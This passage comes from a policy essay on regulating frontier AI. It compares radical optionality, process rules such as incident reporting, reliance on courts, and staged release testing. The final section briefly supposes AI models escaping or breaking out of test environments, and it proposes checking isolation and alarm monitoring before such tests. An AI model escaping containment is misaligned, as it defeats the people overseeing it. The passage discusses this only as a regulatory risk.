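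### Prepare, investigate or leave it to the courts

Winter and Bullock recommend what they call radical optionality, which means avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. They want reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security at AI companies and much more hiring of experts. They think taxpayers rather than developers should bear most of the cost. Their example of a light burden is a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which would in effect have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

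They want governments to spend almost without limit because the stakes are so high, and they argue that even a 5% chance of a measure being useful would justify it many times over. This goes too far, because it would justify almost any programme whose supporters claimed a small chance of success. Most of the measures on their list can be defended without this argument.

A bigger weakness is that knowledge alone does not preserve the option to act. An agency with excellent evidence but no authority would have to wait for Congress, which Winter and Bullock note passed only 27 laws in 2023. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because governments could abuse them, and they think the US Department of War appears to have done so in its contract dispute with Anthropic. They do suggest conditional rules, and a narrow trigger written into law in advance would best address both delay and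 abuse. The government could use the power only while the condition held, and a court could check whether it did.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reaches a similar list from a different starting point. It separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a label that lists the ingredients is a process rule. The paper argues that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules because they produce the missing evidence.

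One group's 15 recommendations include registering frontier models, having outsiders assess risks, and reporting incidents. By the group's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one. The group also explains that voluntary disclosure is not enough because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since a document that warns of a risk can be used against them in court. Unless the law requires such records, a careful company may choose to learn less about its own models.

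One objection to information rules is that they lead to harsher ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That reply is too optimistic, because a frightening but unrepresentative incident can easily start a cascade. Still, this risk is a better reason to publish context with each report than to keep lawmakers ignorant.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for almost no new law. He says people have repeatedly marvelled at a new technology, then feared it, then regulated it badly, and that general laws on fraud, negligence and crime already cover most of what AI can do wrong. In his view, legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, large companies shape the resulting rules, and agencies find those rules so laborious to revise that they become fixed. Winter and Bullock give an example that supports his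 argument, a 1992 law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

Dickinson's argument holds for defamation by chatbots or fraud with faked videos, where victims can sue and judges can refine the law one case at a time. But a lawsuit needs a harm for the court to judge, so it works much like the tax on actual damage that Guerreiro and colleagues analyse, and it fails for the same reasons when a developer is overconfident or cannot pay. Dickinson's warning about rigid rules applies most to a detailed code for testing today's models and least to a duty to report the results.

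Fast progress makes all three approaches harder. If AI starts improving twice as fast, a yearly review has to deal with as much change as a review every two years did before. Case law falls furthest behind, because it may take years to settle one question. Preparation and process rules cope better because they keep information coming in, but only if some official can act on it without waiting for a new law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei complained in June 2026 that legislation moves very slowly compared with AI.

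### When the test itself is dangerous

Staged release assumes that the first stage is fairly safe. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with a thousandth of the users does a thousandth of the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but the harm from a model that escapes does not depend on how many people were using it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test.

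In the invented example, the value of testing falls from 40 to 32 if 5% of harmful models do all their damage during the test. If a quarter do, testing is worth nothing and a ban is just as good. A better test would not help with those models, because they would do the damage before anyone saw the results.

Guerreiro and colleagues consider the extreme case in which nobody can undo the first release. A trial then serves no purpose, and the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. For a catastrophe, applying that rule again requires probabilities that nobody can supply.

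Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by adding an earlier stage. Before a developer tests a model that might be able to break out, an inspector could check that the test computers have no route to the internet, that someone is watching the alarms, and that staff will stop the test if an alarm sounds, which OpenAI's staff did not do.
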